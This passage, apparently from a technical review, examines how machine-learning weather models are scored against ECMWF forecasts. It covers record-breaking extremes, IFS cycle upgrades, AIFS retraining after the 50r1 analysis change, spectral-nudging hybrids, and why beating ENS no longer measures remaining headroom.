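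The calculation is equivalent to raising any member or outcome below the threshold to the threshold, then computing the ordinary CRPS. Suppose the record is 40 °C and four members forecast 37, 39, 41 and 43 °C. They become 40, 40, 41 and 43 °C. If the temperature reaches 42 °C, the score is 0.88 °C. If it reaches only 38 °C, the score is 0.38 °C because two members were above the record. An ensemble with every member below 40 °C would score 2 °C in the first case and 0 in the second, so the score penalizes both missed records and false alarms. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, it restores the correct order, with 0.018 for the perfect forecast, 0.019 for the climatology and 0.575 for the extremist.

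A single forecast first needs converting into a distribution. Biegert and colleagues do this with EasyUQ, the order-preserving method behind the potential CRPS, and call the result the threshold-weighted potential CRPS:

twPCRPS(x, y) = twCRPS(F̂, y),

where F̂ is the distribution that EasyUQ assigns to the single forecast x. Because the record differs from month to month, they subtract it from both the forecast and the outcome before fitting, so that zero always marks the record.

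They applied the score to 2020 forecasts from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, using ERA5 as the truth for all four and taking monthly records from 1979 to 2019. GraphCast beat HRES on every variable, type of record and lead time they considered, including high and low pressure and heavy precipitation. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative models in most settings. For values above the 99th percentile, FuXi did best in 28% of combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%. The results were broadly similar with ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth.

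This can be true even if GraphCast's raw forecasts of records are too low, because the potential score is unaffected by such errors. A forecaster who has seen temperatures reach 41 °C several times after GraphCast predicted 38 °C will give a record of 40 °C a reasonable chance the next time it predicts 38 °C.

For records, however, no forecaster could have achieved this score at the time. EasyUQ builds its distributions only from outcomes in the data used to fit it. If those data end before the test year, they contain nothing beyond the existing record, so every model gives a new record a probability of zero and gets the same score. Biegert and colleagues could rank the models on records only because they fitted the distributions to the 2020 outcomes. Their result is evidence that the learned forecasts contain useful information about records, but using that information in a live forecast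 would need a method that can extrapolate.

A follow-up study, co-authored by Zhang, examined why the two groups disagreed. According to Biegert and colleagues, it compared HRES with operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, another learned model, on the heat, cold and wind records of 2022. All four models started from the same analysis fields and were scored against them. Selecting observed records again favoured HRES. On the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, HRES was best at short lead times but had no consistent advantage after that. Most of the difference between the rankings came from poor calibration of the raw forecasts rather than a poorer ability to distinguish record days from others. HRES therefore seems to have a real advantage over these single learned forecasts in the first days, though a smaller one than the original test suggested.

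### Ensembles on the heat of 2022

Comparing ensembles avoids the conversion, because an ensemble can give a record some probability even if the ensemble mean stays below it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* compares ENS with WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast on 2 m temperature over land in 2022. The forecasts run from 12 hours to five days ahead, with HRES-fc0 as the truth. A record is a value above the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 for the same grid cell, month and hour of the day, so an unusually warm night can also be a record.

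Because weather services usually post-process their ensembles, the study also includes a version of ENS corrected by EMOS (ensemble model output statistics), a common method for this. EMOS replaces the members with a bell curve whose mean μ and variance σ² depend on the ensemble's mean m and variance s²:

μ = a + b·m + a seasonal term,

σ² = γ + δ·s².

The numbers a and b correct the average error, and the seasonal term lets that correction vary over the year. The numbers γ and δ correct a spread that is too narrow or too wide. The study fitted them to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, separately for each grid cell and lead time, then applied them to forecasts from 2022.

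Suppose ENS has a mean of 30 °C and a variance of 1, and its past forecasts at this place have been 1 °C too cold with too little spread. The fit might give a = 1, b = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5. Without the seasonal term, the corrected forecast has a mean of 31 °C and a variance of 2. The chance of breaking a record of 33 °C rises from about 0.1% (if the raw forecast also follows a bell curve) to about 8%.

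The table uses the Brier score to evaluate forecasts of whether a record will be broken. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it is not. A forecast of 30% therefore scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 otherwise. The first three rows are for forecasts three days ahead.

| Measure | WeatherNext 2 | GenCast | ENS after EMOS | Raw ENS |
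|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in overall CRPS over raw ENS | 25% | 17% | 14% | – |
| Improvement in Brier score for records over raw ENS | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Observed records divided by forecast records | 0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Records above every member, all lead times | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

EMOS brings ENS close to GenCast on the overall CRPS but leaves it further behind on records. For extremes in general, the learned ensembles were significantly better than the corrected ENS in 279 of 280 combinations of model, score, threshold and lead time. EMOS is only a simple stand-in for a weather service's procedures, which may also combine several models and include a meteorologist's judgment.

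The last row of the table counts only days on which a record fell, so it leaves out false alarms. EMOS does best there, partly because it forecasts records too often. Its ratio of 0.72 means that it forecast about 39% more records than occurred. WeatherNext 2 misses almost as few records and forecasts nearly the right number, which is a better result. It also has 64 members, compared with 50 for ENS, so it is slightly more likely to have at least one above the outcome, but this effect is small compared with the gap in the table.

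In the July 2022 heatwave, for example, London's temperature on 19 July was above every ENS member in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles, particularly GenCast, still gave substantial probability to values near the observed temperature. The learned ensembles were not better everywhere. In Brussels they first forecast too much heat and corrected this as the day approached, whereas ENS was too cool throughout.

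The study also suggests why HRES did well in earlier tests. When a record was broken, HRES was above the ENS mean in more than 80% of cases, which the study attributes to a single run not being smoothed towards an average. It may also have helped that HRES had the same fine grid as HRES-fc0, while the coarser ENS of 2022 could not represent as much of the local terrain.

### Records that exist in only one dataset

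ERA5 contains 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022 under the definition used in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818. Only 317,268 cases appear in both, about half of the ERA5 records and 40% of those in HRES-fc0, although many of the others fall on nearby days or grid cells.

Part of the reason is that all the thresholds come from ERA5, because HRES-fc0 has no archive of comparable length from which to calculate its own. If HRES-fc0 is always 1 °C warmer than ERA5 on some mountainside, it will break the ERA5 record there even in ordinary hot weather. Over tropical land, however, Van Velthoven and colleagues find that monthly maxima tend to be lower in HRES-fc0 than in ERA5. The March 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan is clear in ERA5 but weak in HRES-fc0. The effect can be larger for wind. Zhang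 and colleagues counted 338,235 wind records in HRES-fc0 in 2020, more than six times as many as in ERA5.

Scoring against ERA5 instead of HRES-fc0 removes most of the learned ensembles' advantage on heat records. WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast still have a better Brier score than ENS at 12 UTC, which is daytime over most land, but ENS has the better score at 00 UTC. Most of their deficit comes from records that exist only in HRES-fc0. Both models were trained on HRES-fc0 and give these records a higher probability than ENS does, which counts as a hit when HRES-fc0 is the truth and as a false alarm when ERA5 is. By contrast, the version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat ENS on records in 2020 with ERA5 as the truth, but did worse than ENS with HRES-fc0.

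Weather station observations can help settle this because neither learned model trained on them directly, although both analyses assimilate them. The study compared the forecasts with observations from 5,778 stations, using each station's own record from 1979 to 2017. WeatherNext 2 improved on the Brier score of ENS by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast improved on it by 7% and 16%. About half of the station records were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ENS. These shares are much higher than on the grid, as expected at single points, but the ranking is the same as with HRES-fc0.

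The learned ensembles also have better error-corrected scores than ENS in the study, whichever dataset is treated as the truth. This is weaker evidence than the station result, because the correction becomes unreliable for the rarest events and the corrected score is no longer proper. Together, the two results make it likely that the learned ensembles really do forecast record heat better than ENS, though how much better remains uncertain.

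### Cold, wind and larger margins

Van Velthoven and colleagues extend the ensemble comparison to cold and wind and to lead times of up to ten days, again over land in 2022. They tested the learned models WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a reduced version of GenCast with a 1° grid. The table gives each model's improvement over ENS in the threshold-weighted CRPS for records, with ERA5 as the truth. A negative number means ENS was better.

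| Record | Learned ensembles | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | All four | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Cold | All four | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |
| Wind | WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast | 16% to 19% | Still better than ENS |
| Wind | GenCast-mini | −29% | Still worse than ENS |

They then raised the threshold beyond the record, in steps based on how much the local monthly extreme usually varies from year to year. If learned models couldn't predict values far beyond the old record, their advantage should shrink as the threshold rises. For heat, it grew, to between 55% and 62% at two standard deviations beyond the record in two-day forecasts. For wind, only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead of ENS at every threshold and lead time.

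The heat result is less impressive than it looks. ERA5 has only 28 cases of heat that far beyond the record, many of them probably from the same few events. Nearly all the gain comes from days without such heat, because ENS forecast it about eight times too often. Even with the threshold set at the record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in two-day heat forecasts comes from days without a record. On days when a record was broken, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than that of ENS. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but they do not show whether a learned model can forecast an unprecedented temperature when one occurs.

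The excess of heat records in ENS forecasts probably also depends on which dataset is used as the truth. The finer-grid comparison, which used HRES-fc0, found that ENS forecast too few heat records. ENS has a different typical climate from ERA5, so the same forecasts can have too many records relative to one dataset and too few relative to the other. Against HRES-fc0, the three models trained only on ERA5 were generally worse than ENS at the record threshold but mostly better at thresholds well above it.

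The results are clearer for cold. In the 203 cases where temperatures fell two standard deviations below the record low, all four learned ensembles did better than ENS in two-day forecasts. WeatherNext 2's average score was 0.38 °C, about half that of ENS (lower is better). This is direct evidence against the idea that learned models generally cannot forecast beyond the local record.

### Rain, cyclones and unfamiliar weather

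Both ensemble studies rely mainly on weather from 2022, when ENS still had its older, coarser grid, so they do not establish how large an advantage the learned models have over the current ENS. Neither includes rain or tropical cyclones. Biegert and colleagues scored record precipitation, but only for single forecasts and against ERA5, whose rainfall data are a weak reference. Twice-daily values on a grid also leave out wind gusts, short local peaks and the length of a heatwave.

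A local record is also an imperfect test of extrapolation. A learned model trains on the whole globe, so a temperature that has never occurred in one region may be ordinary in another. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast forecast the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because similar weather had occurred elsewhere. But they also mention that FourCastNet forecast the strongest tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. Retraining a model without the most extreme events, as in the FourCastNet experiment, tests extrapolation more directly than counting local records.

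## How ECMWF's own forecasts change over time

ECMWF has upgraded the IFS three times since 2022, so the version of ENS in the 2022 tests of record heat, cold and wind is no longer in use. Each new version, called a cycle, changed both the forecasts and the analyses, so "better than ECMWF" means a different standard in each test year.

| Start date | Cycle | Change to HRES and ENS | Effect compared with the previous cycle |
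|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2023 | 48r1 | ENS grid goes from 18 km to 9 km | ENS better by 2–6% for most surface variables and by 1–3% for most upper-air variables |
| 12 November 2024 | 49r1 | HRES and the ENS control run become identical | One-day CRPS in the northern winter better by 11% for 2 m temperature and 12% for 10 m wind |
| 12 May 2026 | 50r1 | HRES ends as a separate product | Tropical temperature and wind better by up to 7%, but ENS CRPS for precipitation and 10 m wind worse by up to 3% |

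### How the baseline moved

*IFS upgrade brings many improvements and unifies medium-range resolutions* (Lang, Schepers and Rodwell) compares Cycle 48r1 with its predecessor on about 550 ensemble forecasts from June 2020 to April 2023. Besides the gains in the table, the new ENS placed tropical cyclones up to 10% more accurately and reduced errors in their central pressure by around 20%.

Most published wins over ENS were against its coarser, 18 km version. GenCast beat that version on 2019 weather. The 2020 scores for GenCast and Sonny-ENS, and both ensemble studies of the 2022 records, also used ENS at 18 km. FGN's test year included both the 18 km and 9 km versions, and AIFS ENS was compared only with the 9 km version. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES rather than ENS on 2018 weather, and HRES already had a 9 km grid.

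Gains of 1–6% are too small to cancel GenCast's largest leads of 10–30%, but they are about as large as the operational GenCast's average lead, which was 5.6% in the months before the upgrade.

Cycle 49r1, introduced on 12 November 2024 (ECMWF, *Forecast upgrade improves wind and temperature predictions*), brought larger gains near the ground. In *IFS upgrade improves near-surface wind and temperature forecasts*, Roberts, Ingleby and colleagues attribute these gains to several changes, including the use of 2 m temperature observations in the main assimilation, a better land-surface model and a new way of randomly varying the model physics. The gains shrank with lead time, to 2% for 2 m temperature and 6% for 10 m wind by day ten.

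Suppose a learned model beats ENS by 5% on some target, and ENS then improves by 11%. If the old ENS has a CRPS of 100, the learned model has 95 and the new ENS has 89, so the learned model is now about 7% worse. But the learned model's score may improve too, because part of the ENS gain comes from a better analysis, which the learned model can also start from. Only the gain from the IFS forecast step is limited to ENS.

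The baseline can also become easier to beat. Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025), in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, report that most scores improved, but that the CRPS of ENS for precipitation and 10 m wind at stations got up to 3% worse. In Cycle 49r1, the ensemble members' 10 m winds differed too much from one another, and Cycle 50r1 cut this spread by 15%. The average wind over a grid cell varies less than the wind at one station, so an ensemble with a realistic spread for grid cells looks too narrow at a station. When they allowed for this mismatch, they found almost the same CRPS for wind in both cycles, and the loss for precipitation halved. In the usual station test, which doesn't allow for it, an unchanged learned model could still gain up to 3% on ENS.

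A forecast's score can get worse because the analysis used to evaluate it has improved. In Cycle 48r1, ECMWF greatly increased the number of satellite wind measurements it assimilates over the sea. HRES forecasts of tropical surface winds then scored worse against ECMWF's analysis, but not against observations. In the earlier thermometer example, the forecast was 2 °C too cold but only 0.5 °C from the analysis. If more observations double the weight given to the correct reading, that difference doubles to 1 °C, although the forecast is the same and the analysis is closer to the truth.

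### The end of HRES as a separate product

Until June 2023, HRES was ECMWF's only medium-range forecast on the 9 km grid. Once ENS used the same grid, its unperturbed control run was as accurate as HRES on average, though small technical differences could still make the two forecasts differ on a given day. With Cycle 49r1, ECMWF removed those differences and ran both to 15 days at 00 and 12 UTC, so it was computing the same forecast twice.

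With Cycle 50r1, ECMWF stopped the old control run and gave its name to the HRES data stream. The forecast that researchers used as the HRES baseline is now called "ENS control". A paper that compares a new model with "HRES" on weather after 12 May 2026 is using this renamed forecast.

### How a better analysis made learned forecasts worse

Cycle 50r1 changed the analysis more than a typical upgrade does. Tony McNally, ECMWF's head of Earth system assimilation, states in Sleigh's *Model cycle updates*, a joint set of slides from May 2026, that the new analysis is more accurate, yet starting AIFS from it made the AIFS forecasts significantly worse. The clearest case is temperature over Arctic sea ice:

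1. The new cycle has a new ocean and sea-ice model. It passes the thickness of the ice and the depth of the snow on it to the atmospheric model, which could not represent snow on sea ice before.
2. Snow insulates the air from the warmer sea below the ice, so the temperature near the surface changes, especially in winter.
3. The short forecast used in data assimilation comes from this model. Few thermometers on the ice can correct it, so much of the change passes into the analysis.
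4. A learned model fine-tuned on older analyses has learned how temperatures near the ice usually develop in those analyses. It now receives starting states that do not fit.
5. Its forecast tends to return to the old pattern or to treat the difference as real weather. The error can then spread in later steps.

The last two steps are the likely explanation. ECMWF has not traced them inside a network, but its tests are consistent with them. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (*Farewell to the external AI models*, 2026) ran the IFS and five learned models on weather from 21 January to 20 March 2026. They started the learned models once from the old analysis and once from the new one. They scored upper-air forecasts against the analysis each run had started from, and surface forecasts against weather station observations.

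The IFS improved with the new cycle. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, which were not fine-tuned on operational analyses, hardly changed. GraphCast, AIFS v1.1 and Microsoft's Aurora, which were, all got worse, GraphCast most of all. Its six-day forecasts at 850 hPa became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, although its average error over the northern hemisphere changed little.

Fine-tuning on operational analyses thus seems to make a model more accurate but more dependent on the version of those analyses. The evidence is only suggestive, because the five models differ in many other ways and the test covered a single winter. A stricter test would compare two copies of the same network, one fine-tuned and one not.

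### Retraining AIFS

Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in 2 m temperature rose by up to 20% when they started AIFS v1 from the new analysis. ECMWF therefore had to replace AIFS v1 on the same day that it upgraded the IFS. The AIFS developers had about five months of prototype 50r1 analyses to work with, covering mid-May to September and December 2024.

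*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two strategies for adapting the model to the new analysis. The first added a final round of training on the prototype data alone. Depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, the network either overfitted, learning the peculiarities of those few months, or did not adapt enough to the new analysis. The second strategy mixed the prototype data with the older operational analyses in the last stages of training. It worked better, and ECMWF used it for AIFS v2. Google also included 50r1 data in the training of WeatherNext 3.

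Results varied by region. Chantry and colleagues report that the 2 m temperature error of AIFS Single in the Arctic was up to 30% higher in v2 than in v1.1. The starting data and the truth used for scoring also differ between the two, because v2 was started from and scored against the 50r1 analysis, while v1.1 was started from and scored against the 49r1 analysis.

Chantry and colleagues attribute the loss to v2 not having fully learned the new temperatures over snow-covered ice. This is plausible because December was the only winter month in the prototype data. The loss may also be partly due to v2's forecasts being less smooth, which raises RMSE somewhat. The new temperatures may also be harder to predict. When Cycle 48r1 introduced more realistic snow on land, 2 m temperatures varied more in both the analysis and the forecasts, and the RMSE of HRES rose.

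AIFS v2 does better in two other comparisons. AIFS Single v2 outperforms v1.1 when both start from the 50r1 analysis and are scored against it, so the retraining helped. AIFS ENS v2 also still generally forecasts Arctic 2 m temperature better than the new ENS when both are scored against observations. This is good evidence for places with weather stations, but most stations are on land and the largest losses are over sea ice, so the observations cannot rule out a real loss over the ice.

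ECMWF's machine-learning baseline has also changed with AIFS v2. Clare and colleagues report that AIFS Single v2 forecasts at 50 and 100 hPa are as accurate as v1 forecasts with a lead time three days shorter. A comparison with v1 therefore understates how well ECMWF's machine-learning system now forecasts the stratosphere, previously one of its weak points.

ECMWF did not retrain the outside models. It had run several of them experimentally alongside the IFS since 2023, and by 2026 it was running Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora and FourCastNet twice a day from its own analysis. It stopped running them on 12 May 2026. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues cite the decline in GraphCast's and Aurora's performance as one reason. They also note that Pangu-Weather and Aurora do not forecast precipitation, that newer probabilistic models have replaced GraphCast and FourCastNet, and that the German, Canadian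 and American weather services now publish forecasts from their own machine-learning models. Anyone can still run the four models from ECMWF's open data, but GraphCast and Aurora will probably score worse when started from current analyses than they did in their original tests.

### Steering the IFS with a learned forecast

ECMWF is also testing a change that would make the baseline itself partly learned. The method, called spectral nudging, pulls the large-scale flow in an IFS forecast towards an AIFS forecast and leaves the smaller features to the physics-based model. In simplified form, the equation for a large-scale variable becomes

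rate of change = IFS physics − (IFS value − AIFS value) / 12 hours.

A special version of AIFS first makes a complete forecast from the same starting state. The IFS then runs as usual, in steps of 7.5 minutes. At every step, it moves toward the AIFS forecast, removing about 1% of the difference in features more than about 2,000 km across. If the IFS is 1 °C warmer than AIFS over a wide region, this pull alone would reduce the gap to about 0.4 °C in 12 hours. The pull acts only on temperature (adjusted for humidity) and the rotation of the wind. It builds up over roughly the first 12 hours, and it is applied only up to about the top of the troposphere because learned models have no consistent advantage above that.

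The results of the two experiments are in Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, and Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*. Both experiments used IFS Cycle 49r1 on a 9 km grid. The table gives each gain as extra lead time at the same accuracy.

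| | Single forecast | Ensemble of 50 members |
|---|---|---|
| Test period | June 2024 to February 2026 | October 2025 to May 2026 |
| Gain in the tropics | Up to 1.5 days | Up to 2 days |
| Gain outside the tropics | 12–18 hours | About half a day |
| Improvement at weather stations | Typically 3–5% (RMSE and anomaly correlation) | Typically 1–3% (CRPS) |
| Extra cost of the IFS run | 13% | 9% |

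The nudged single forecast also had fewer busts, which are six-day forecasts with an anomaly correlation below 0.4 for 500 hPa geopotential. The total over Europe, North America and East Asia fell from 32 to 17.

AIFS Single produces smooth forecasts, so some of the gain in RMSE could come from smoothing. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because after ten days the nudged forecast had almost as much variation at every scale as the ordinary IFS. The ensemble result is stronger evidence that the gain doesn't come mainly from smoothing, because the CRPS does not reward smoothing in the same way. In the ensemble, each IFS member was nudged towards the AIFS ENS member with the same starting state, which kept the members from converging on one forecast.

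AIFS ENS loses most of its lead in the troposphere when compared with this hybrid. Their upper-air scores are very similar, although AIFS ENS remains somewhat better for tropical temperature. Near the ground, the hybrid is much better for 10 m wind, while AIFS ENS is much better for 2 m temperature. The hybrid underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones by roughly 10–15 knots, compared with 23–30 knots for AIFS ENS.

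The hybrid would therefore be a harder baseline than ENS, but it would not be independent of machine learning. Comparing a new model with it would partly mean comparing that model with AIFS, so the result would not measure the gap between learned and physics-based forecasting. Polichtchouk and colleagues acknowledge in the ensemble paper that hybrids "blur the distinction" between the two kinds of system. The hybrid's scores also depend on AIFS's training data. Fine-tuning AIFS on data up to 2020 instead of 2023 made some scores of the nudged single forecast up to 10% worse. ECMWF could still keep an ordinary IFS run for comparison, because it can switch the nudging off.

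The current IFS already uses some machine learning. Roberts and colleagues describe how ECMWF used it in Cycle 49r1 to model the microwave radiation that sea ice emits, so that the assimilation could use more satellite data. This affects the analysis far less directly than nudging would affect the forecast.

### ERA6 and the next upgrades

Cycle 50r1 is still the current version in December 2026. Sleigh gives the second quarter of 2027 as the target for Cycle 50r2, a technical update that should not change the weather forecasts. The next scientific upgrade, 51r1, will probably have to wait for ECMWF's next supercomputer. AIFS v3 was provisionally scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, but v2 still appears to be in operation. On 4 December, *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) announced a separate experimental version of AIFS for forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

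Sleigh expects most IFS upgrades to require a new version of AIFS, because they change the data it starts from. A model that starts directly from observations would avoid this. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, an experimental system of this kind that the centre began bringing into real-time use in November 2026.

ERA6, the successor to ERA5, will bring a larger change to training and scoring. According to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), ERA6 has a 14 km grid instead of 31 km, uses IFS Cycle 49r2 instead of the 2016 cycle 41r2, and includes an ocean model. Where ERA6 corrects a bias in ERA5, networks that learned the bias will score worse when ERA6 is the reference. Researchers will have to rescore older models against ERA6 before comparing them with models already tested against it.

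ECMWF expects to publish the first ERA6 data towards the end of 2027, covering 2007 onwards. Many learned models train on data from 1979 onwards, and the first release will cover only about half of that period, so ERA5 will probably remain in use for training for some time after the release.

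## How much improvement remains and why beating ECMWF no longer shows it

In November 2026, Cheon presented a learned ensemble, trained on a few older GPUs, that beats ENS on nearly every standard target. Google DeepMind's FGN, which took far more computing to train, still has clearly lower errors than Cheon's model. Beating ENS therefore no longer distinguishes a good model from the best one. It also doesn't show how much forecasts could improve beyond both models.

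### Beating ENS after 2.7 GPU-days of training

Cheon's model, Sonny-ENS, consists of three neural networks with 68.9 million parameters each. They forecast on a coarse 1.5° grid in 12-hour steps. Each network's forecasts differ because of dropout, which switches off a random tenth of certain values inside the network. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but Sonny-ENS keeps it on during the forecast and makes new random choices for every member at every step. Each network supplies 17 members, for a total of 51.

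Training has three stages:

1. One network learns single 12-hour steps from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2018, with a loss based on RMSE. This takes about 40 GPU-hours.
2. The network then makes two forecasts from each starting state, with different dropout, and learns to lower the fair CRPS of the pair. This takes about 13 GPU-hours.
3. Three copies of the network train on chains of steps covering 24 to 72 hours, again with the CRPS. This takes about 12 GPU-hours.

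The total is 65 hours (2.7 GPU-days) on an NVIDIA A40, a previous-generation data-centre GPU. A full 15-day ensemble forecast takes 69 seconds on one A40.

For 2022, Sonny-ENS had a lower CRPS than ENS on 96% of 570 targets. On a shorter list of 133 headline targets (seven variables at lead times from one to ten days), its CRPS was lower on all of them, by 8.3% on average. The margin was largest for 2 m temperature (16.8%) and smallest for 10 m wind (4.2%). The results for 2020 were almost the same. Sonny-ENS benefited from starting from ERA5, which matters most in the first days, and ENS still used its 18 km grid. Even so, a version of Sonny-ENS with less than a third as many parameters, trained in 1.3 GPU-days, also beat ENS on average.

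*U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) did this with little compute in April 2026, before Sonny-ENS. It combined dropout and CRPS training with a U-Net, a standard network design from image processing. U-Cast matches or exceeds both GenCast and ENS on the 1.5° grid after less than 12 GPU-days of training on the much faster H200. By comparison, Cheon lists 896 H100 GPU-days for AIFS ENS.

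The next table compares three learned ensembles on one scale. The scores are approximations derived from the average percentages that Cheon reports. The compute figures are only a rough guide because the processors differ in speed.

| Ensemble | Training, in processor-days | Headline CRPS in 2022 (ENS = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast, operational version | 160 (Google TPU) | About 94 |
| Sonny-ENS | 2.7 (A40) | About 92 |
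| FGN | 490 (Google TPU) | About 86 |

FGN's headline CRPS is 6.3% lower than Sonny-ENS's. Its real advantage is probably larger, because FGN started from operational analyses in this test but was scored against ERA5. FGN's lead over ENS is about 14% in this test, compared with 10.8% in the 2023 test described earlier. The 2023 test used different targets, a different ground truth and, for half the year, a higher-resolution version of ENS.

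### Why the share of targets won no longer ranks models

Sonny-ENS beats ENS on all 133 headline targets, so no model, including FGN, can win more. Counting wins also treats a 0.1% lead the same as a 20% lead.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the share of targets a model wins against ENS levels off as the model improves. Suppose the model's lead is normally distributed across targets, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The average lead then determines how many of 570 targets the model wins.

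| Average lead over ENS | Share of targets won | Targets won out of 570 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 285 |
| 4% | 84% | 480 |
| 8% | 97.7% | 557 |
| 12% | 99.9% | 569 |
| 16% | Over 99.9% | 570 |

Increasing a model's lead from zero to 8% adds 272 wins, but increasing it from 8% to 16%, an equally large improvement in the forecasts, adds only 13. When models already win on nearly every target, a difference of one or two percentage points in their share of wins can therefore reflect either a large difference in quality or a few targets that happen to suit one model. The share is more useful when two models are close. For example, Sonny-ENS beats the operational GenCast on 69% of the 570 targets, which fits its average lead of 2.2%.

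Even then, the result depends on the list of targets. Sonny-ENS looked about even with ArchesWeatherGen in 2020 on the 70 headline targets available for both, winning 49% of them and doing 0.5% worse on average. But it looked clearly better on a longer list of 190 targets, where it won 72%.

The targets also overlap heavily, as they did in GenCast's test. Cheon's 570 targets combine 19 variables with 30 lead times, spaced only 12 hours apart. Fifteen of the variables are geopotential, temperature, humidity and two wind components, each at three heights.

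If N results all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent results. With 570 targets and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten. With a correlation of 0.3 it is about three. These correlations are illustrative, but they show why 547 wins out of 570 are not 547 separate pieces of evidence. The overlap doesn't make the win over ENS doubtful, since the average lead is large and appears in two different years. It matters when a paper ranks two learned models by a small difference in their shares.

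### A gain over ENS is not headroom

The average lead over ENS doesn't have a ceiling at 100% of targets, so it ranks models better. But it measures the distance from ENS, while headroom is the distance to the lowest error that anyone could achieve. The two are connected by

share of the gap closed = (ENS − model) / (ENS − floor),

where each term is a CRPS and the floor is the lowest achievable one. Take ENS at 100 and a model at 86, about where FGN stands. If the floor is 80, the model has closed 14 of 20 points, or 70% of the gap, and a perfect successor could lower its CRPS by only 7%. If the floor is 40, the model has closed 14 of 60 points, or 23%, and more than half of its remaining error is avoidable. The win over ENS is identical in both cases.

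The lowest achievable forecast error is above zero because the starting state never fully determines the weather. Good calibration doesn't show how close a model is to that minimum. Sonny-ENS has a nearly ideal spread–skill ratio of 0.99, but FGN has a lower (better) CRPS. A climatology can also be well calibrated, even though it contains no information about the coming week.

The lowest achievable forecast error also depends on whether the starting state can be improved. With today's observations and analysis fixed, it is the error a perfect forecast model would still make. More accurate starting states would lower it, so an estimate of the remaining improvement that assumes them overstates what a new network could gain when started from the current ECMWF analysis.

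No one has measured the floor directly, but some evidence limits it from one side or the other. Any improvement already achieved gives a lower bound on headroom. Experiments that use information no forecaster could have, such as the weather of the following two weeks, give something closer to an upper bound.

### Lower bounds from better models, blends and corrections

FGN provides the simplest lower bound on the remaining room for improvement. Its headline CRPS is 6.3% below that of Sonny-ENS, so Sonny-ENS could have improved by at least that much. The comparison does not show how much FGN, the best model in it, could still improve.

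Blending can give a lower bound even for the best model. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the RMSE of their average is lower by a factor of

√((1 + ρ) / 2).

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the root-mean-square error by 2.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and by 13% if the correlation is 0.5. If a blend beats its best member, that member had not reached the lowest achievable error, because information that was already available could improve it.

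In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested this on temperatures at weather stations around the UK from November 2024 to January 2025. They combined AIFS ENS with MOGREPS-UK, a physics-based regional ensemble that the Met Office runs on a 2.2 km grid. At each lead time, they gave the better of the two a weight of 80% and the other 20%. MOGREPS-UK was more accurate up to four days ahead and AIFS ENS at five days, but the blend beat both at every lead time. The blend also performed best in a separate check on July 2025.

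Two features of the test make the blend look somewhat better than it is. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues chose which model got the larger weight using scores from the same months they tested on. They also didn't correct for ensemble size. MOGREPS-UK has 18 members, and the blend adds 50 from AIFS ENS. Under the plain CRPS, the extra members could improve the score by about 2% when MOGREPS-UK has the larger weight, even if AIFS ENS contributed no new information.

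Sop Nkuiate and colleagues also found that blending MOGREPS-UK with either ENS or AIFS ENS worked better than blending the two ECMWF ensembles with each other. This is partly because MOGREPS-UK is strong over the United Kingdom, but they found too that ENS and AIFS ENS are not very diverse as a pair. Both start from the same states, and AIFS ENS was trained on ECMWF analyses. A small gain from blending them is therefore weak evidence that either is near the lowest achievable error, because they may be wrong in the same ways.

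Statistical post-processing gives another lower bound on how much forecasts can still improve. In the study of the 2022 records, EMOS improved ENS temperature forecasts by 14%, and Sop Nkuiate and colleagues found that it helped AIFS ENS about as much as it helped a physics-based ensemble. Part of such a gain at stations comes from learning local conditions that a coarse grid cannot represent. That part matters to a weather service forecasting for one town, but it does not necessarily mean that the model's forecast of the large-scale weather can improve.

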